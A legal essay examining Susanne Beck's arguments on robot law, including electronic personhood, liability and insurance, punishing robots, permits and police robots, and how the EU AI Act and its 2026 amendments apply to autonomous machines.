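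With strict liability and compulsory insurance, the rider would owe the full 900,000 euros and the insurer would pay, up to the limit of the policy. Insurance makes this possible by pooling the risk. Suppose that 10,000 of these chairs are in use and ten cause an accident of this size every year. The annual damage is nine million euros, so a premium of 900 euros per chair would cover it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. A separate fund of 200,000 euros for each chair would tie up two billion euros in total and pay only two million of the nine million euros in damage. Strict liability laws often cap the amount owed too, but legislators can set the cap at several million euros without requiring anyone to set aside that sum for each machine.

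Legislators could close the gap by requiring the electronic person to buy insurance. But the rider could buy the same policy, and the victim would be no worse off if the law still treated the chair as a thing.

### The case for a separate status

The best argument for a separate status comes from contracts rather than accidents. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, argues that people lose a great deal of control when software makes autonomous decisions, and that law focused only on humans can't fill the resulting gaps in responsibility. Wendehorst, who opposes electronic personhood, gives an example of such a gap. If a bank employee makes a mistake when checking a customer's creditworthiness, the bank is liable even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the bank uses software for the same task, the prevailing view is that it is not liable, provided it bought the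 program from a recognised company and used and monitored it properly.

Teubner would give such software partial legal capacity, so that it could count as the bank's assistant and the bank would be liable for its wrong decisions. The program needs no fund because the bank pays. According to Forster and Rieder, Teubner requires that the software act purposefully, communicate with its environment and decide under uncertainty. It meets the last condition if its developer can neither reconstruct a decision nor predict the next one. Wendehorst would reach the same result without a new legal status by applying the rule on human assistants to highly autonomous machines by analogy. This is simpler but depends on courts accepting the analogy.

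Forster and Rieder go further than Teubner and would add electronic persons to the Civil Code as a third category, alongside natural and legal persons. Legislators could then tailor rules to robots instead of stretching the existing categories. A robot could make its own contracts, which would avoid the problems with messengers and representatives, and it could be liable where no human is. Giving a robot only the capacity to make contracts would not fit the Civil Code. Full legal capacity would go too far because it would raise the question of whether robots can marry or inherit, a point for which they cite Beck's 2013 chapter.

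They concede that a fund does not reliably protect victims against insolvency, and that even with a register it may be impossible to say where a piece of AI is located. Their historical examples include a lawsuit in ancient Asia Minor, in which landowners sued a river that had flooded their land. The river lost, and its fine was paid from ferry fares. People would likewise have to supply the money for an electronic person. They end cautiously, saying that the boundary between human and machine should remain fundamental.

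### The case against

Wendehorst rejects the electronic person altogether. She thinks that treating machines like humans in even a few respects would encourage ethically dubious confusion. Since the machine would need its own assets anyway, she considers a new type of company, an "e-GmbH", the more obvious choice. Forster and Rieder consider this a detour that would add company-law problems. In Wendehorst's view, strict liability and compulsory insurance would achieve the desired results much more easily. The lecture slides *Digitalisierung und Recht* (2018) also call wider strict liability the better option.

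Wendehorst also doubts that autonomy causes most of the gaps in liability. If a robot mower runs over a child's foot, the user will usually be liable already, because nobody may use a dangerous and unpredictable machine near children's feet. She sees more serious gaps where many devices are connected and nobody can find the cause of the damage, where updates are hard to classify, and where the harm is new, such as a loss of privacy. An electronic person would not help much with the first of these gaps, because the victim still wouldn't know which robot to sue.

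Wendehorst has the better argument on compensation. The fund would be most useful if insurers refused to cover robots, as Beck feared in 2010. But in that case manufacturers and users could pay into one common fund for all robots, which would spread the risk without requiring any robot to be a person. Gless, Silverman and Weigend accordingly list a private compensation fund and insurance as alternatives to making the machines liable.

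### Robots as offenders

In criminal law, the question is whether a robot could deserve punishment. Gerhard Seher devoted a chapter of Gless and Seelmann's 2016 volume to whether intelligent agents can be "persons" in criminal law. Gleß and Weigend had answered no in 2014 because, in their view, these agents are not aware of their own freedom, do not understand themselves as beings with a past and a future, and can't grasp what rights and obligations are.

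Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, object that nobody can prove free will in humans either. Society attributes freedom to people and holds them responsible on that basis, and it might one day do the same with robots. Most Western countries already punish companies, so an offender need not be human. The argument is a strong reply to demands for proof of a robot's inner life, but it doesn't show that punishing a robot would achieve anything.

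Simmler and Markwalder cite page 229 of Beck's 2009 article for the expectation that robots will one day make decisions much as humans do. They cite pages 229 and 230 for the point that debates about neuroscience have left it unclear what criminal law assumes about human abilities. The article therefore seems to cover the foundations of criminal responsibility as well as liability for accidents.

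In *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, an undated article in the magazine Horizons, Markwalder says that punishing a robot would show society that the norm still applies, even to robots. A court could restrict the robot's computing capacity or have it scrapped. Ganseforth (2021) notes that reprogramming or destroying a robot penalizes its operator, not the robot. Weigend considers punishing robots neither coherent nor feasible at present, and would rather extend companies' responsibility to the robots they control.

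In the same magazine article, Beck again accepts that some accidents will go unpunished, but she wants clear civil liability so that victims still receive compensation. She discusses the electronic person as a way to achieve this.

### The European Parliament

In February 2017 the European Parliament took up the idea in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Paragraph 59(f), quoted in bidt's *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, mentions a specific legal status, in the long run, for at least the "most sophisticated autonomous robots". As electronic persons, these robots would have to make good any damage they caused. Parliament asked the European Commission only to examine this status among other possible solutions, although Forster and Rieder describe the resolution as a call to grant it. The same paragraph lists compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register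 as separate items, so legislators could adopt all three without creating electronic persons. It also lists limited liability for those who pay into a fund. In the invented case above, such a limit could prevent the cyclist from recovering the missing 700,000 euros even from a programmer proven to have made a mistake.

Robotics researchers opposed electronic personhood in an open letter. According to Horizons, they thought the status was premature and that its supporters overestimated what AI could do. In slides from July 2018, Beck listed open questions about electronic personhood, including whether it makes sense and what its social consequences would be.

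In October 2020 Parliament itself dropped the idea. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause can nearly always be traced to someone who built, used or interfered with them. It proposed making operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, up to two million euros for death or injury, and requiring them to carry insurance. That would have covered the cyclist's 900,000 euros in full if such wheelchairs had counted as high-risk.

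Some German lawyers continued to work on the electronic person as a legal status. Kleiner (2021) drafted it in the book *Die elektronische Person*, and Linardatos (2021) examined its structure in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*. But neither the EU nor Germany had introduced the status by the end of 2026. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that supply and use AI systems, and the new product liability rules make manufacturers and other businesses liable, not the product.

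## Whether robotics needs laws of its own

Legislators could introduce the electronic person by adding a few paragraphs to the Civil Code. A separate robot law, covering everything from road safety to police work, would be a much bigger change. Beck asked in the title of the 2010 lecture whether Germany needed one, and answered no. She argued that lawyers should apply existing law to robots, and that where it fails, legislators should add provisions to the relevant statute. She thought a new provision should prevent or reduce harm, settle conflicts and balance the interests involved, without disproportionately restricting the rights of researchers, manufacturers and users.

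Beck quotes an American provision that shows how small such an addition can be. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the US states, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. The drafters therefore did not have to settle whether the program is a messenger or a representative.

Beck's broad definition of "robot" is a reason to avoid a single code. Wheelchairs, telephone assistants and armed guards endanger different people in different ways, so a law for all of them would either be very abstract or repeat existing traffic and medical device law. Beck also thought it was too early for one, telling the University of Würzburg in 2010 that much of the technology was still in its infancy. That reason gets weaker as robots become common. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann also started from the existing legal framework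 in 2012, but gave more attention to law as a tool for regulating technology in general.

### Permits

Robots make some decisions themselves, so Beck considers them more dangerous in principle than other machines. The danger begins before they go on sale, because developers can hardly test a robotic wheelchair for pedestrian zones without using it near pedestrians. A permit procedure allows an authority to examine the machine first.

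But refusing a permit restricts researchers' freedom of research, users' freedom of action, and usually manufacturers' freedom to pursue an occupation. Beck concludes that the state may interfere only if important individual interests, such as life or health, are in danger.

Suppose the Würzburg group wants to test its wheelchair in a pedestrian zone. The authority may refuse only if no milder measure would protect the pedestrians. If limiting the chair to walking speed and requiring an assistant with an emergency switch would be enough, it must allow the test on those conditions. But the authority has to judge a danger that is hard to predict, both for this chair and for robotics as a whole. Beck therefore wants legislators and authorities to follow the research closely and adjust the rules. Temporary permits with conditions suit this approach better than a final approval or refusal.

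Germany has since introduced such a scheme for driverless vehicles. Under the 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, these vehicles need an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and may drive only in an approved area, and a human supervisor must be able to switch them off remotely. This is the kind of addition Beck had in mind, but it came eleven years after the lecture and would hardly cover a self-steering wheelchair.

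### Police and robots

Beck expected most robots to be connected to the internet, which would let the police spy on them or even take over the controls. She considered this a more serious intrusion than a remote search of an ordinary computer, which was already controversial. Nobody knows how a wheelchair with a passenger will react when someone interferes with its software. It is also unclear when the police would be entitled to intervene, for example if someone uses a robot in a dangerous but legal way. Beck said no statute regulated any of this.

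That was true of steering a robot, but less true of searching one. The Federal Constitutional Court had set strict conditions for secret computer searches in 2008, and since 2009 a statute had allowed the Federal Criminal Police Office to carry them out against terrorism. In 2017 legislators gave investigators a similar power for other serious crimes in section 100b of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Investigators may alter the system only as far as they must to collect data, so they may not use this power to steer a wheelchair.

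Beck objected that the rules on the police's own robots presuppose tools under an officer's full control. This matters most when someone gets hurt. When an officer fires a gun, a court can examine the decision to fire. If a patrol robot acting autonomously knocks down a demonstrator, there may be no such decision to examine. Beck advised the police to use these robots cautiously until legislators had dealt with the problem. Since 2018, Bavaria's police act has had an article that lists the surveillance measures in which drones may be used and forbids arming them. This keeps the decision to use a weapon away from drones, but the article does not cover robots on the ground.

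### Banning a social development

Permits and police rules deal with dangers to particular people, but Beck also asked whether legislators should stop a development merely because it might change society for the worse. She cited the AI expert David Levy, who predicted that by 2050 people would hardly be able to tell humanoid robots from humans and would have them as friends and lovers. Affection would become a service for those who could pay. People might grow dependent on machines and drift apart, and employers might prefer robots to human workers. Beck took these worries seriously but argued against a ban.

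Beck argues that unease and possible unwanted effects don't justify restricting the rights of researchers and developers. This is convincing for research, which the Basic Law protects especially strongly, but elsewhere German legislators have more room than she suggests. In 2008 the Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on sex between adult siblings, over the dissent of Winfried Hassemer, whom Beck cites against excessive criminal law. Since 2021, section 184l of the Criminal Code has made it a crime to sell, buy or own sex dolls that look like children. Supporters feared that the dolls would make users more likely to abuse real children, and critics replied that nobody had shown this. The section would presumably cover childlike sex robots too, so Germany already bans one type of artificial partner because of a feared effect.

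Beck also argues that law has no lasting effect if it doesn't correspond to social reality. This is an argument only against unpopular bans. Law can also change attitudes. German legislators gave children a right to a non-violent upbringing in 2000, when many parents still thought a slap was harmless. Fewer do now, though the statute is probably not the only cause.

Beck's best argument is that a social change can't easily be broken down into acts to forbid. If a widower buys a care robot and after a year prefers its company to his daughter's, nobody has done anything wrong at any point. Banning the robot would deprive other people of care. Banning a particular feature, such as a lifelike face, would also affect robot museum guides and would still allow a charming voice. Beck considers a ban on robotics as a whole utopian, partly because of globalisation. But with some technologies, legislators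 can define the acts to forbid. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, for example, bans human cloning and is still in force.

Beck adds that the gains and losses occur in different areas of life and can't be clearly weighed against each other. The widower's robot may relieve his exhausted daughter but also lead her to visit less often. This uncertainty favours allowing the robot only because the Basic Law requires the state to justify restricting citizens' freedom. Beck would let society deal with the change and use law to soften the worst consequences. That is sensible for companion robots, which will spread gradually, but not for a technology whose first serious failure can't be undone.

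### The case for a general framework

Beck's approach depends on someone noticing each gap in the law and on the responsible legislators filling it. The European Parliament instead called for EU-wide rules in its resolution of February 2017, which also raised the idea of electronic persons. It asked the Commission to propose common definitions of smart autonomous robots, work out which robots should be registered, and consider a European agency for robotics and AI. Common rules would keep the 28 member states from regulating the same machine differently. But Parliament still treated vehicles, drones, care robots and medical robots separately.

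The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing to a general law. The European Commission argues on its web page *AI Act* that existing legislation offers some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Beck had started from much the same observation but concluded that amending existing law would be enough.

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they have a body, so it covers much of what Beck calls robots. It bans some practices and imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, who must control risks, make the system record events and enable humans to oversee it. It imposes few or no duties for most other systems. Other laws still largely govern compensation and punishment.

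Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the required standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus has delayed the duties without fixing this overregulation.

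### Robots return to their own fields

For robots, the Omnibus's delay matters less than its transfer of machinery to the part of the Act where each sector's own law takes over. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that the changes affect autonomous machines and robots. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were in this part of the Act from the start. Most robots in the engineers' sense will therefore come under the law of their own field, as Beck recommended, although the requirements come from the general Act.

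Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain. They imagine a warehouse forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver then faces Beck's tracing problem, because no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

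The Act's own rules for AI in products start on the same day in 2028, so the move to sector law does not in itself cause the wait. The risk is that the Commission will be late, because duties already in the Act now depend on a further legal step. If the Commission keeps to the text, the driver should get the missing record, because the new requirements must reflect the Act's rules on logs. Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The Omnibus expressly includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so such braking is covered for now.

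### Bans on particular practices

The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. These bans mostly fit Beck's view. She ruled out a general ban on robotics but wanted the law to prevent violations of individual rights, and the people these systems score or record have such rights.

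The newest ban is a harder test. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced in June 2026 that Parliament had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Providers violate the ban if their system is intended to create such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without much technical effort and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A general image generator with reliable safeguards remains legal.

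Here legislators identified specific acts they could forbid within a development they didn't want, which Beck had thought almost certain to fail. They also met her condition that a ban should protect individuals, at least when the image shows a real person. When it shows a child who doesn't exist, the ban has to be justified by wider effects, such as more demand for images of real abuse.

A few months earlier, Beck and Nussbaum (2026) had written about such images in *KI ohne Verantwortung?* ("AI Without Responsibility?"). They discuss how Grok, the AI tool built into the platform X, produced masses of sexualised deepfakes of real women and minors within days. They see this as more than misconduct by individual users, because one company controlled the tool, its design and the distribution of the images. They ask how far criminal law reaches the operators of such platforms, including Elon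 Musk. Beck still starts from existing law, as she did in 2010, but she is now concerned with a company's power over a whole system.

According to the Silbersalz Festival, Beck also advises government and legislators and campaigns for responsible development that puts humans first. The festival lists her as a member of the working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics at Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI. Her membership doesn't show which rules she favours. A better clue is the motto she chose for her 2020 article on the diffusion of responsibility, a warning against acting with yesterday's logic in times of change.

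### Keeping pace

Passing a general law is not faster than amending individual statutes. Germany regulated automated cars in 2017 and driverless ones in 2021. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its rules will apply in 2028. Even then, manufacturers may keep selling a high-risk model if its first unit was on the market before the deadline and they don't significantly change the design.

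Amendments work well for machines such as cars, which already have a responsible authority and a statute. They work less well when the same technology appears in many fields. If one developer supplies the same faulty vision software for wheelchairs, forklifts and delivery robots, several authorities may have to discover the fault separately. A general duty to keep logs and report serious accidents would help, and each field could still set its own speed limits and permit conditions. Similarly, the AI Act's restrictions on live facial recognition by the police apply whether the camera is on a drone, a patrol robot or a lamp post, which is an advantage over Bavaria's drone article.

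But a general law can also fail to cover a machine if it relies on the categories of particular fields. A wheelchair is normally a medical device, and AI used as a safety component of such a device is high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the device. Manufacturers of ordinary powered wheelchairs assess their products themselves. Unless medical device law puts a self-steering wheelchair in a higher class, the high-risk duties could fail to apply to it, even though it moves among pedestrians and learns from its rider.
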